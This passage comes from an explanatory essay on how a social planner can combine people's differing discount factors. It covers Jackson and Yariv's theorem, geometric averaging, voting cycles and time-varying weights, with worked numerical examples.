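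The weighted average fails the postponement condition because of its present bias. Constantine and Patience refuse to give up 10 units now for 15 next period, but accept the same exchange if it starts one period later. The pessimistic planner never reverses its decision this way when the alternative is a level status quo, because delay multiplies each person's valuation of the project by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged.

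Translation invariance rules out some concerns about fairness. Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* gives an example with two generations. A planner might prefer welfare levels of 10 and 8 to levels of 14 and 4, because the later generation is badly off. The same planner might prefer 14 and 1,004 to 10 and 1,008, because the later generation is very well off. Translation invariance forbids this pair of preferences, since both choices are about whether to move four units from the earlier generation to the later one. These numbers already measure welfare, so an objection to the axiom must rest on a concern for equality itself, not on the fact that rich people benefit less from extra goods.

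Giving up translation invariance also has odd effects, because welfare that is the same under two options can then change which one the planner prefers. Chambers and Echenique consider a planner who uses the pessimistic criterion with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8. The planner prefers one unit in the second period to two units in the third. If both options also include five units in the first period, the planner prefers the two later units. The five early units add little to the patient person's scaled valuation, which becomes the lower of the two valuations for both options and therefore determines the choice.

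The journal version, *On Multiple Discount Rates* (2018), replaces the agreement criterion with a "multi-utilitarian" rule. The planner considers several weightings of the discount factors and judges each stream by the weighting that values it least. With only one weighting, the rule is the weighted average. If the weightings include, for each discount factor, one that gives it all the weight, the rule is the pessimistic criterion.

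Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, object that the weighted average isn't cautious enough and that the pessimistic criterion treats all the factors in the set as equally credible. They still judge each option by its lowest valuation, but first add a penalty to each factor's valuation, which is larger for less credible factors. A penalty of 0.02 on Ben's factor raises the lowest valuation of building the barrier from −0.05 to −0.03. That is above the −0.037 for leaving the town unprotected, so the planner builds. The penalties express the planner's confidence in each factor and, like the weights in a sum, have to be chosen.

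### The case for geometric averaging

*Decreasing Impatience* (Chambers, Echenique and Miller, 2021) gives an argument for the geometric mean. A planner ranks dated rewards, each a single benefit that arrives on a single date, by combining individual discount functions into a collective one under three conditions. First, if everyone prefers one dated reward to another, the planner must too. Second, the planner's comparison of two dates may depend only on how individuals compare those dates. Third, if the planner combines people's preferences again at a later date, treating that date as the present, the rankings must stay the same.

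Only a weighted geometric mean meets all three conditions. The third requires the weight at year 100 to equal the weight at year 50 multiplied by the weight that averaging again in year 50 would give to welfare 50 years later. For Ann and Ben, the geometric mean gives year 100 a weight of 0.216 × 0.216 = 0.047, as required. The equal-weight sum gives it a weight of 0.186, but the condition requires 0.341 × 0.341 = 0.116. A planner using this sum today values welfare in year 100 at 55% of welfare in year 50, but would value it at only 34% after averaging again in year 50.

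The arithmetic mean of the factors also meets the conditions if everyone discounts at a constant rate, but it fails when people's factors change from year to year. Suppose one person has a factor of 1 for the first year and 0.25 for the second, and another person has the same factors in the opposite order. Both value a unit in two years at 0.25, so both would rather have 0.3 units now. Using the arithmetic mean for each year gives 0.625 × 0.625 = 0.39, so the planner waits even though both people would rather not. The geometric mean gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same value both people assign.

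Geometric averaging can violate unanimity over whole streams, because the planner may reject a stream that everyone prefers. For Constantine and Patience, the geometric mean of 0.5 and 0.8 is about 0.632, which gives collective weights of 1, 0.632 and 0.4. Suppose a proposal raises each person's welfare by 4.1 units now, lowers it by 13 next period and raises it by 10 in the period after. Constantine gains 0.1 on balance (4.1 − 6.5 + 2.5), and so does Patience (4.1 − 10.4 + 6.4), but the planner counts a loss of about 0.12 and blocks the proposal. This conflict cannot arise between single dated rewards, and Chambers and colleagues say their argument makes most sense for those. That is a serious restriction because public projects usually have costs and benefits on many dates.

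The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the least patient people. Suppose a third resident with a factor of 0.5 joins Ann and Ben, and all three have equal weight. Under the equal-weight sum, the collective weight at year 100 falls from 18.6% to 12.4%. Under the geometric mean, it falls from 4.7% to about 10⁻¹¹, so one very impatient person in three can leave the far future with almost no weight. The sum falls less because each person's contribution is at least zero, so the newcomer can reduce the collective weight by at most a third.

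### When people discount hyperbolically

The choice of averaging rule matters much less if people discount hyperbolically. At year 100, the earlier pair, with weights of 1/(1 + 0.05t) and 1/(1 + 0.2t), value a unit of welfare at 16.7% and 4.8% respectively. The arithmetic mean of these values is 10.7%, their geometric mean is 8.9%, and a single hyperbola with the average constant of 0.125 gives 7.4%. After 1,000 years, the highest of these three collective values is only about 1.5 times the lowest. By contrast, for Ann and Ben, the equal-weight sum after 1,000 years is more than 300 million times the value given by a constant factor of 0.97.

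Anchugina and colleagues prove that the hyperbolic constant that matches the average falls steadily further into the future. For this pair, it starts at 0.125, the arithmetic mean of the two constants, drops to 0.083 by year 100 and approaches 0.08. These people's weights can't be scaled to have equal totals, because a hyperbolic discounter's weights add up to infinity over an endless future.

A group can also become more patient about more distant periods even as each of its members becomes less patient. Anchugina and colleagues compare this to a finding in research on how long machines last. A mixture of components whose individual failure rates rise very quickly can have a failure rate that eventually falls, because the weaker components fail first and the sturdier ones remain. Similarly, when discount weights are added together, the least patient people's terms become negligible first,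 leaving those of more patient people.

### When people can trade consumption over time

So far, everyone has shared the same consumption. If consumption is private, people with different discount factors can trade. Ben can borrow from Ann to consume more in the early years and repay her later, and both prefer this to consuming equal amounts every year. Payments can also settle the dispute over the barrier. If Ann pays Ben's unit of the cost as well as her own, she gives up two units for a benefit she values at 3.7, and Ben pays nothing for a benefit he values at 0.06.

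Economists often summarize a trading economy by a representative consumer, an imaginary person who would choose the economy's total consumption at its market prices. Jouini's *Equilibrium approach* describes a standard way to construct this consumer, which it credits to Negishi. The consumer's utility in each period is the highest weighted sum of individual utilities that can be achieved by dividing that period's total consumption among individuals.

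Christian Gollier and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 2005 that the representative consumer's discount rate is an average of the individual rates, weighted by each person's tolerance for uneven consumption. A person's tolerance, T, determines how strongly their consumption responds to a gap between the market rate of interest, r, and their own discount rate, ρ. Their consumption grows by T(r − ρ) a year, so it rises if they are more patient than the market and falls if they are less patient. If total consumption is constant, these changes must add up to zero, and the market rate equals the representative consumer's discount rate. For two people, this gives

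r = (T₁ρ₁ + T₂ρ₂)/(T₁ + T₂)

Suppose that total consumption is constant and that Ann and Ben have the same utility function and start with equal consumption. In the table below, γ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. When a person's consumption rises by 1%, the value of a further unit falls by γ%.

| γ | Ann's share of consumption in year 100 | Representative consumer's discount weight at year 100 |
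|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Almost 100% | 36.6% |
| 0.5 | More than 99.9% | 25.9% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 18.6% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 11.6% |
| Very large | Close to 50% | 4.7% |

The top row is Ann's own discount weight, the row for γ = 1 matches the equal-weight sum, and the bottom row matches the geometric mean. If Ann and Ben hardly mind uneven consumption, Ben consumes early and by year 100 Ann consumes nearly everything, so her patience alone determines what that year's consumption is worth. If they mind it strongly, both keep consuming similar amounts, and Ben's impatience still affects that value.

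Starting wealth also affects the value of the far future. Chambers and colleagues study a market in which people don't mind uneven consumption, so whoever is willing to pay most for a year's supply gets all of it. Suppose Ann and Ben have incomes that lead Ben to buy the first 20 years' consumption and Ann to buy the rest. The price of consumption falls by 5% for each year of delay up to year 20 and by 1% after that. Consumption in year 100 then costs 0.95²⁰ × 0.99⁸⁰, or 16%, of what it costs now.

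Pakhnin describes a 1982 result by Truman Bewley for an economy in which people can borrow freely and differ in patience. In the long run, only the most patient person has positive consumption, because everyone else has borrowed against their wealth to consume early. This happens in every efficient allocation, even if the difference in patience is tiny. Pakhnin concludes that efficiency becomes a doubtful ideal when people's discount factors differ. The outcome is even harder to defend if an impatient person in the model represents a family lasting centuries, because the descendants who repay the debts never agreed to the loans.

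Limits on borrowing prevent this outcome. In a 1980 model by Robert Becker, people can save but cannot borrow, so the impatient always consume at least part of their wages. The most patient people still end up owning all the capital, and their discount factor determines the long-run interest rate. An economist who took the town's discount rate from such a market would get Ann's 1%, which does not reflect Ben's preferences.

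## Why unanimity and a single discount factor leave one person in charge

A planner for Ann and Ben might want to use one constant discount factor, as governments do when they publish an official discount rate, and to follow Ann and Ben whenever they agree. Jackson and Yariv proved in 2015 that the planner can do both only by adopting the discount factor of someone in the group. The town must then give welfare a century ahead either Ann's weight of 36.6% or Ben's of 0.6%. The barrier is worth building only if that weight is above 10%, so the town builds it only if the planner adopts Ann's factor.

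### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 2 in their article concerns a group that shares one stream of consumption. Every member discounts exponentially, but members may get different momentary utility from the same consumption. The planner ranks streams by a collective utility function, which may be a sum, a minimum or anything else that meets three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone finds one stream at least as good as another, so does the planner, and if everyone strictly prefers it, so does the planner.
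- Smoothness: the function is twice continuously differentiable, so slopes give a good estimate of the effect of a small change in consumption.
- "Time consistency" in Jackson and Yariv's strong sense, which combines stationarity with time invariance.

At any one date, the last condition means that putting the same first period in front of two streams never changes their ranking, and that the ranking never depends on periods in which the streams are identical. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that a planner with continuous preferences of this kind must discount exponentially with a single discount factor, β.

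Periods in which two streams are identical don't affect how the planner ranks them, so the planner's valuation is a sum with one term per period. Postponing both streams by one period shifts every term one period later. This leaves the ranking of every pair of streams unchanged only if each period's term is a fixed multiple, β, of the term before. Time invariance then means that the planner uses the same β every year.

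The pessimistic planner from the previous section fails this condition, because adding five early units to both options reversed the planner's choice. The weighted sum also fails it, because it is present-biased.

### Why a compromise factor fails

Koopmans' result does not determine β, but unanimity restricts it. Unanimity rules out a factor higher than everyone's. A planner who uses 0.995 a year would give up one unit now for 1.007 units next year, valuing the later amount at 1.002. Ann values it at 0.997 and Ben at 0.957, so both would refuse. Unanimity also rules out a factor below Ben's, because the planner would then refuse some trades of this kind that both Ann and Ben would accept.

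Ruling out discount factors between Ann's and Ben's requires a comparison over three periods. Jackson and Yariv illustrate this with one person who cares only about the present (a factor of 0), another who counts all periods equally (a factor of 1), and a planner who uses the average, 0.5. Everyone's utility equals consumption. The group can consume either 10 units in each period, or 11 in the first, 4 in the second and 16 in the third.

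- The impatient person compares 10 with 11 and prefers the uneven stream.
- The patient person compares 30 with 31 and also prefers the uneven stream.
- The planner compares 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 with 11 + 2 + 4 = 17 and prefers the level stream.

The same construction works against any compromise. Take a change that adds 1 unit now, removes 2/β units next period and adds 1/β² units in the period after. A planner with factor β values it at 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. A person with factor βᵢ values it at

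1 − 2(βᵢ/β) + (βᵢ/β)² = (1 − βᵢ/β)²

This square is positive for everyone whose discount factor differs from the planner's. Reducing the first gain very slightly makes the planner reject the change, while everyone with a different factor still wants it. So unless someone in the group has exactly the planner's factor, the planner rejects a change that everyone wants.

Overruling Ann and Ben can matter very little. If the town uses a discount factor of 0.97 and the three periods are successive years, they each gain only about 0.0004 units for every unit moved. It matters more over longer intervals. Suppose a project gives each resident one unit now, takes away ten in year 50 and gives them 22 in year 100. Ann values it at +3.00 and Ben at +0.36, but the planner values it at −0.13 and blocks it.

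Jackson and Yariv use a longer rearrangement, over five periods, to show that the planner must adopt one person's momentary utility function as well as that person's discount factor. If several people share the discount factor, the planner can average their tastes. A group in which everybody has the same discount factor therefore has many acceptable objectives. The conflict comes from differences in patience, not from differences in taste alone.

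Jackson and Yariv call the resulting objective dictatorial, but Pakhnin points out that the word usually has a stronger meaning in social choice theory, where a dictator's preferences prevail whatever anyone's preferences are. In Theorem 2, the planner may pick a different person for each population, for instance whoever has the median discount factor. The theorem still implies that, for a given population, nobody else's discounting affects the ranking.

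Two changes to the premises let everyone keep their influence, though both raise other issues. One is to let the weights on people change over time, and the other is to apply the unanimity requirement only when all generations agree.

### Private consumption and beliefs

The conflict is sharper when people consume separately. Stéphane Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) considers a planner who respects unanimity, is time-consistent and ignores past consumption. Individual utilities must then be additive over time, and the social objective must be a weighted sum of them. If the planner's preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

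With an equal-weight sum, the planner would rather give Ben two units now than Ann one unit now. If both gifts come 50 years later, Ann's unit counts for 0.61 and Ben's two units for 0.15, so the planner favors Ann. Adopting one person's preferences doesn't help if a gain for one person that harms nobody else must always count as an improvement, because the planner would then have to discount Ben's consumption at Ben's rate and Ann's at Ann's.

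In a companion paper, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, Zuber (2011) notes that macroeconomists generally use stationary welfare functions. He finds that, for people who live several periods, stationarity is compatible with unanimity only if they all share one constant discount rate and the planner is utilitarian. Jackson and Yariv say that their theorem implies an analog of Zuber's, because a planner who can rank every private allocation can also rank those in which everyone consumes the same. Zuber's theorem does not imply theirs. In *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, Hayashi (2011) rejects the premise about the past and argues that what has already happened should influence collective decisions.

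In the 1990s, Philippe Mongin proved a similar theorem about beliefs. He showed that, under certain conditions, a planner cannot combine people's differing probabilities into one shared probability and still respect unanimity. A discounted sum over periods has the same form as an expected utility over possible states of the world, with suitably scaled discount weights in place of probabilities.

The two results are only partly alike, and Jackson and Yariv stress that neither follows from the other. If people have the same tastes and disagree only about probabilities, the planner can use an average of their probabilities, because that average is also a probability. But an average of two different exponential discount functions isn't exponential, so disagreement about discount factors is enough to cause a conflict, even among people with identical tastes.

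### Whether unanimity deserves respect

We can split the town's blocked project into two parts. One pairs half of the year-50 cost with the immediate gain, and the other pairs the remaining half with the gain in year 100.

| Part of the project | Ann (0.99) | Ben (0.95) | Planner (0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 1 now, lose 5 in year 50 | −2.03 | +0.62 | −0.09 |
| Lose 5 in year 50, gain 22 in year 100 | +5.03 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
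| Whole project (rounded separately) | +3.00 | +0.36 | −0.13 |

Ben wants the project for its first part and puts up with the second, while Ann wants it for the second part and puts up with the first. The planner considers both parts mildly harmful. Ann and Ben both vote for the project, but for opposite reasons, so it is not obvious that their agreement alone should lead the planner to approve it.

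Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) develops an objection of this kind. The Pareto principle, another name for unanimity, applies whether people share a preference for the same reasons or for different ones. Mongin calls agreement for different reasons spurious and argues that a planner has no duty to preserve it. On this view, the planner may keep a discount factor of 0.97 and reject the project.

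Spurious agreement is most troubling when it rests on conflicting beliefs. If two countries both want a war because each is confident of winning, at least one is mistaken, and better information could end the agreement. But Ann and Ben expect the same gains and losses in the same years, so learning more facts would not end their agreement. Buyers and sellers also agree to trades for opposite reasons, and few people object to that. A planner who blocks the project makes both residents worse off by their own standards.

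This reply is convincing if Ann and Ben differ only in how much they care about later welfare and bear all the consequences themselves. If Ben discounts heavily because he expects the town to be abandoned, his discount factor is partly a forecast, and Mongin's objection applies. If the residents who pay in year 50 are not yet born, they haven't agreed, so the unanimity covers only some of the people affected.

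John Broome rejects the principle for a different reason. In a passage from his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, reproduced in *Pareto principle*, he calls it a hybrid that links people's preferences to the general good. He would link preferences to what should come about, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good. Ben's discount factor fits easily into the democratic version, but in the other version it matters only if a loss in year 50 really is less bad for Ben because it comes later.

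### Choices that involve only one reward

The average factor works well for simpler choices. If people choose between a benefit on one date and a larger one later, anyone whose factor is above some threshold waits and anyone below it doesn't. When Ann and Ben are on the same side of the threshold, every factor between theirs is too, so the planner can use any compromise without overruling them. The same is true if the future consists of only two periods.

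When a project has effects at three dates, support for it can switch twice as the discount factor rises. People with a factor below about 0.963 or above about 0.977 favor the town's project, and those in between oppose it. Ann and Ben therefore favor the project, but the planner, with a factor of 0.97, opposes it.

Uncertainty about timing brings the conflict back even when there is only one reward. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, study time lotteries, in which a fixed reward arrives at a random date, as with research projects whose completion dates are uncertain. They assume that each person maximizes expected discounted utility, which is the reward's value times the person's average discount weight over the possible dates. A planner who respects unanimity, is stationary and also maximizes expected discounted utility must again copy one person's preferences.

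They then drop the requirement that the planner maximize expected discounted utility. Suppose a reward will arrive either now or in 100 years, with equal probability. For Ann, this is as good as a reward certain to arrive in 37.9 years, because 0.99³⁷·⁹ equals her average weight of 0.683. For Ben, whose average weight is 0.503, the equivalent delay is 13.4 years. The planner averages these delays, with equal weights in this case, and treats the lottery as a certain delay of 25.7 years. The planner also needs a discount rate to compare rewards of different sizes. This rate is the harmonic mean of Ann's and Ben's continuously compounded rates, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.983 a year.

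Mu and colleagues prove that unanimity and stationarity together allow only rules of this form, with any choice of weights. Such a rule ranks options in the same way as a product of the individuals' expected discounted utilities, each raised to a fixed power. Delaying both options equally multiplies Ann's utility by one number and Ben's by another. This would change their relative weight in a sum, but it multiplies the product for each option by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

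The cancellation requires a single reward. If the residents also consume something before the reward arrives, that consumption adds to each person's total utility instead of multiplying it, and the order can change. Theorem 2 therefore still applies to streams of consumption, including most public projects.

The averaging rule also violates the expected-utility axiom about mixing options, which is among the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. The planner is indifferent between the lottery above and a certain delay of 25.7 years. If each option is replaced by a coin toss between that option and an immediate reward, the planner treats the toss involving the lottery as equivalent to a delay of 11.4 years and the toss involving the certain delay as equivalent to one of 10.4 years. The planner is no longer indifferent, even though both options were mixed with the same chance of an immediate reward.

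Expected discounted utility does not describe individuals very accurately either. It implies that people always prefer a random date to a certain date with the same average delay. Mu and colleagues cite an experiment by DeJarnette and colleagues in which only 2.9% of subjects chose the random date in all five decisions, while 84.7% chose the random date in some and the certain date in others. This weakens the case for requiring a planner to follow expected discounted utility, but it also casts doubt on the assumption that the individuals follow it.

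Relaxing expected utility helps less when people hold different beliefs. In a note on preferences under uncertainty, Zuber considers a wide class of alternatives to expected utility and still reaches an impossibility result, unless everyone maximizes expected utility and has the same beliefs.

### Why the median voter loses

A group can also decide by majority vote, without any collective utility function. If the options lie along a line, as tax levels do, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favorite, the median voter's favorite beats every alternative. In votes about the future, the option favored by the person with the median discount factor might similarly win.

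Jackson and Yariv show that this doesn't happen. They add a third person, with a discount factor of 0.5, to the two in their earlier example and have all three vote on three plans. The table gives each voter's valuation.

| Voter's discount factor | Level plan: 10, 10, 10 | Late plan: 11, 4, 16 | Early plan: 12, 4, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 17.5 | 17 | 17.25 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 29 |

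The late plan beats the level plan with the votes of the least and most patient people. The early plan beats the late plan with the votes of the two less patient people. The level plan beats the early plan with the votes of the two more patient people. Majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and no plan beats both of the others. If the group votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

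The median person's favorite, the level plan, loses to the late plan because the most impatient and most patient voters both prefer the late plan. It takes consumption from the middle period and adds some to the first period, which the impatient voter values more, and some to the last, which the patient voter values more. The planner who used the average discount factor failed for the same reason.

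Pakhnin gives a more general version, in which three people with logarithmic utility divide a fixed resource over three periods. Any plan other than the median person's favorite loses to a small shift of consumption between two neighboring periods, supported by the median person and one of the others. The median person's favorite also loses, to a small shift of consumption from the middle period to the first and last. Either of the other voters gains from that shift in proportion to (1 − βᵢ/β)², where β is now the median factor, and the same squared term rules out the compromise planner.

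Jackson and Yariv prove that such cycles exist whenever at least three people have the same momentary utility function and no majority shares a discount factor. They extend the result to many weighted and supermajority rules. Requiring a supermajority may do little to prevent cycles. Pakhnin cites work by De Donder and colleagues, who find that when choices have two or more dimensions, almost any proposal has an alternative that all voters except one prefer. Jackson and Yariv also report that cycles were common when laboratory subjects voted on consumption streams, almost exactly as the theory predicts, though they do not give the figures.

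Cycles disappear if the available plans are limited enough. For instance, if any two plans differ only in how far they shift consumption in one direction, towards the present or towards the future, people at the two extremes can no longer combine against those in the middle.

### Committees that vote on discounting

Several voting procedures avoid cycles by restricting voters' options. Nathaniel Beck suggested in 1978 that each person nominate a favorite plan and the group vote only on those plans. The median person's plan then wins, because voters less patient than the median person prefer it to any more patient person's plan, and voters more patient than the median person prefer it to any less patient person's plan. In a 1996 model by Boylan, Ledyard and McKelvey, two candidates compete in every period by proposing how much to consume, and the outcome is again the median person's plan.

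Borissov, Pakhnin and Puppe proposed a simpler procedure in 2017. The group votes in each period on what share of the remaining resource to consume, and everyone correctly predicts later votes. Suppose three villagers share a stock of 100 tonnes of fish that doesn't grow and has to last three seasons. They have logarithmic utility and discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. In the first season they want to catch 37%, 41% and 57% of the stock, so the middle share, 41%, wins. In the second season, the villager with a factor of 0.8 again has the winning share, 56% of what remains, and in the third they catch the rest. The catches are 41, 33 and 26 tonnes, the same as that villager would have planned alone.

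The villagers have to vote on shares rather than tonnes, because a fixed share lets a smaller catch today lead to larger catches later. If they took later catches as fixed amounts, the first catch would be whatever those amounts left over, and there would be nothing to vote about.

These procedures produce a stable and time-consistent outcome, but they still confirm Theorem 2, because the outcome follows one person's discount factor. It is stable because the patient and impatient villagers never get to propose a package covering all three seasons, even if both would prefer one.

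The median can also leave the far future with very little weight. If the resident with a factor of 0.5 joins Ann and Ben, Ben becomes the median, and the collective weight at year 100 is 0.6%, compared with 12.4% under an equal-weight sum. Pakhnin similarly points out that where long-run interest rates reflect the most patient people, the median voter's discount rate is higher than the market's.

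Experiments suggest that real groups may be more patient than this. Pakhnin reports a study by Denant-Boemont and colleagues in which 60 subjects chose both individually and by majority vote in groups of five. Individuals made the patient choice 42.3% of the time and groups 80.6% of the time. Vote-counting alone would not explain the gap, because if each member independently had a 42.3% chance of voting for the patient option, a group of five would choose it only about 36% of the time.

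In an experiment with 555 subjects, Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues also found that groups of three, who had to agree unanimously, were more patient than individuals. Pakhnin suggests that people in groups exchange information and may stop voting according to their private preferences. If so, the models fail to predict these groups' choices because they treat each voter's discount factor as fixed. But the subjects chose between payments to themselves, so their patience may not extend to benefits for people born a century later.

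## Keeping to a plan or keeping the same weights

In Theorem 2, one person's preferences determine the planner's ranking because the planner must both keep to every plan and apply the same ranking at every date. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that these are separate requirements. If the ranking may change over time, the planner can keep to every plan and still give weight to people with different discount factors.

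Constantine and Patience planned to pass up 10 units in period 1 and wait for 15 in period 2, but took the 10 units when period 1 came. They broke the plan because they added their utilities with equal weights both times. If Constantine's weight had fallen to 38.5% and Patience's had risen to 61.5% by period 1, waiting would have been worth 15 × (0.385 × 0.5 + 0.615 × 0.8), or about 10.3 units, and they would have kept to the plan.

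### Three rankings of the same two streams

Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance each require two of the same three rankings to agree, so any two of these properties imply the third. The equal-weight sum fails stationarity because Constantine and Patience favor the 10 units when the choice is immediate but the 15 when both options are one period away. When that period arrives, their new ranking can't match both of these earlier rankings. They keep their plan if it matches the one they made in advance, and they keep their weights if it matches the immediate one.

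Koopmans, who introduced stationarity, wrote in 1964 that it concerns only the ranking that guides present decisions and implies nothing about the ranking one period later. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none.

An experiment with individuals shows why the properties should be distinguished. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked economics students at the University of British Columbia to choose between an immediate payment and a slightly different payment a week later. They also chose between the same two payments delayed by four weeks, then chose again once the four weeks had passed. At least half of the students were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these had stationary preferences. The rest treated near and distant payments differently but still made the same choice when the date arrived. About half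 of the students who changed their choices had stationary preferences, so present bias could not explain the change.

### How the weights have to change

Suppose that in period t the planner gives person i a weight of wᵢ(t), and is comparing two plans that differ only from period t + 1 onwards. Let Vᵢ be the value that person i will put on the rest of a plan once period t + 1 arrives. In period t the rest of the plan is still one period away, so the planner values it at

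w₁(t)β₁V₁ + w₂(t)β₂V₂ + …

In period t + 1, the planner values the same thing at

w₁(t + 1)V₁ + w₂(t + 1)V₂ + …

These two sums rank all plans in the same order if each new weight is proportional to the old weight times that person's discount factor. The planner must therefore multiply everyone's weight by their discount factor each period, and then rescale so that the weights again add up to one. After t periods this gives

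wᵢ(t) = wᵢ(0)βᵢᵗ / [w₁(0)β₁ᵗ + w₂(0)β₂ᵗ + …]

Time invariance requires the weights to stay the same in every period. A planner can meet this requirement and also keep to the original plan only if everyone with positive weight has the same discount factor.

If Constantine and Patience start with equal weights, Constantine's weight falls to 38.5% after one period. After ten periods it is 0.5¹⁰/(0.5¹⁰ + 0.8¹⁰), or about 0.9%. The equal-weight sum already gave Constantine these shares of influence over periods 1 and 10 when the two first made their plan, and the time-consistent planner keeps using them when those periods arrive.

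Millner and Heal stated the rule as a necessary condition for any group with at least two different discount factors. Ma (2023), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, a published correction to their article, shows that the rule is always sufficient but not always necessary. For instance, if two people have the same discount factor and the same tastes, the planner can move weight from one to the other without changing any decision. The rule is necessary if everyone's discount factor is different, as with Constantine and Patience.

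Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the rule from efficient sharing instead of from a requirement of consistency. The members of a group pool their capital, and in each period they decide how much to save and how to divide the rest. A plan is efficient if no change to it would make one member better off without making another worse off. Alcalá breaks the problem into single periods, in each of which the planner chooses current consumption, the capital to leave for the next period, and the future utility to promise each member. The next-period weights that support those promises are the old weights, each multiplied by that member's discount factor and then rescaled.

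In this construction, the collective discount factor for each period is the weighted mean of the members' factors. For Constantine and Patience it is 0.65 in the first period and 0.685 in the second. Their product, 0.445, is the weight that the equal-weight sum puts on period 2. Alcalá points out that every member's weight tends to zero except the most patient member's, and that a member whose weight reaches zero never regains any.

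### Two descriptions of the same decisions

By period 10, the planner gives a unit of Constantine's current welfare less than a hundredth of the weight of a unit of Patience's. This falling weight doesn't necessarily mean that Constantine loses power, because Millner and Heal prove that the same decisions also follow from constant weights if the planner measures welfare differently.

A forward-looking measure counts only present and future welfare in each period, and gives present welfare a weight of one. A planner who uses it has to reduce Constantine's weight to 0.9% by period 10. Lifetime utility instead counts all welfare since period 0 and continues to discount it from that date. A planner who uses lifetime utility can leave the weights at one half each, and on this description is honoring the original division between Constantine and Patience. Past welfare can't be changed, so it doesn't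 affect the decision. In period 10, the decision depends only on each person's valuation of the future, multiplied by 0.5¹⁰ for Constantine and 0.8¹⁰ for Patience.

Constantine's and Patience's choices can't show which measure is right, because both measures rank future streams the same way. But the measure affects which planner appears to be changing the weights. If lifetime utility is the right measure, a planner who gives equal weight to forward-looking utilities in period 10 is giving Constantine 110 times as much weight as Patience (2¹⁰/1.25¹⁰).

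Lifetime utility is hard to accept as a literal measure of how well someone's life has gone. In period 10, it gives one unit of Constantine's welfare from period 0 as much weight as 1,024 units of his welfare now, and few people judge their lives that way. Lifetime utility makes more sense as a record of the terms on which he and Patience started. On that reading, the case for the weight rule depends on why those terms should still hold.

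### The inheritance of Ada and Bertha

Millner and Heal use a story about identical twins to argue for keeping to the original terms. Ada and Bertha are single, childless and equally wealthy. On their 60th birthday they learn that a distant cousin has died without a will and that they will inherit his fortune. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half.

A time-consistent planner can then leave for good, because each twin will spend her share as she likes. A time-invariant planner who visits ten years later finds the twins' circumstances unchanged, except that they are older and Ada has spent much more of her money than Bertha has. This planner ignores the past and transfers some of Bertha's savings to Ada so that the twins are equal again.

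Suppose each twin inherited $100,000 and earns no interest, and that every year Ada spends 20% of what she has left and Bertha spends 5%. After ten years Ada has about $10,700 and Bertha about $59,900, so the time-invariant planner takes $24,600 from Bertha. The twins would choose these spending rates if they had logarithmic utility, discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95, and a very long horizon. A planner who started from equal shares and followed the weight rule would then give Bertha more weight and want her to have 85% of the remaining money, which is the share she already holds because she has saved more.

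Millner and Heal think most people would want Ada to take responsibility for her spending and would not want Bertha to be penalized for her thrift. They offer two possible reasons. First, Ada may still get some satisfaction from remembering her decade of heavy spending, which a planner should count even though it never shows up in her choices. Second, the date of the inheritance may matter ethically in itself, so that a fair division has to consider everything the twins have enjoyed since then. Bertha would also have less reason to save if she expected a reset.

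Hayashi makes a similar argument with Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. Each has two units of food in summer. The ant stores one unit, and the grasshopper eats both. If they split the ant's unit equally in winter, the ant gets 1.5 units over the year and the grasshopper gets 2.5. A planner who ignores the past has trouble explaining why that is unfair. But Hayashi also thinks a planner who follows an old judgment merely because somebody once made it is a "slave" of the past, and that there should be an ethical reason, valid now, for keeping the agreement. He compares the planner to a court that judges independently but has to trace what happened to work out the right compensation.

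The weight rule depends only on how much time has passed, so it doesn't do this tracing. Suppose an unexpected legal dispute had frozen the twins' whole $200,000 until they were 70. A planner who had set the weights on their 60th birthday and then followed the rule would give Ada about $30,000 and Bertha $170,000, even though neither had spent anything. An equal division seems fairer. In the original story, Bertha's larger share is justified because Ada has already enjoyed most of hers.

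The same problem arises when people share all their consumption. Constantine may have got his way in the early periods, when he cared most, and his low weight in period 10 can be seen as what he gave up for that. But if there was nothing to decide in those periods, he loses his influence without having had anything in return.

Some evidence suggests that couples behave as if their weights shift. Millner and Heal discuss Adams and colleagues' 2014 study of household purchases. The data strongly reject a model in which everyone in a household has the same discount factor and the weights stay constant, but considerably support one in which discount factors differ and the weights follow the rule. Adams and colleagues concluded that differences in patience make households time-inconsistent, whereas Millner and Heal read the same result as evidence of time consistency. The second model is more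 flexible, so it would fit more households anyway, and a good fit doesn't show that couples think about fairness this way.

### When later decisions belong to new people

Ada and Bertha were both present at the division and lived with its results. Millner and Heal contrast them with a nation that discovers an enormous oil deposit. The revenue will pay for public goods over many generations. Some citizens are greedy and want to discount later generations heavily, while others are benevolent and want to discount them lightly. The citizens alive in each period decide how much oil to extract.

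Millner and Heal expect each generation to strike its own compromise between its avaricious and benevolent members. If the mix of opinions stays the same, so will the weights, and the nation's choices will be time-invariant. They therefore think time invariance may describe choices between generations better than time consistency does. They offer this as a prediction and don't claim that people should behave this way.

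Binding later generations to the first generation's weights can leave people with little say because of a division made before they were born. Suppose that in every generation, half of the town's residents discount like Ann and half like Ben. If today's residents start with equal weights and the rule continues to apply, the impatient residents of year 100 will have 1.6% of the weight. Ada's critics could point to her spending, but these residents will have spent nothing.

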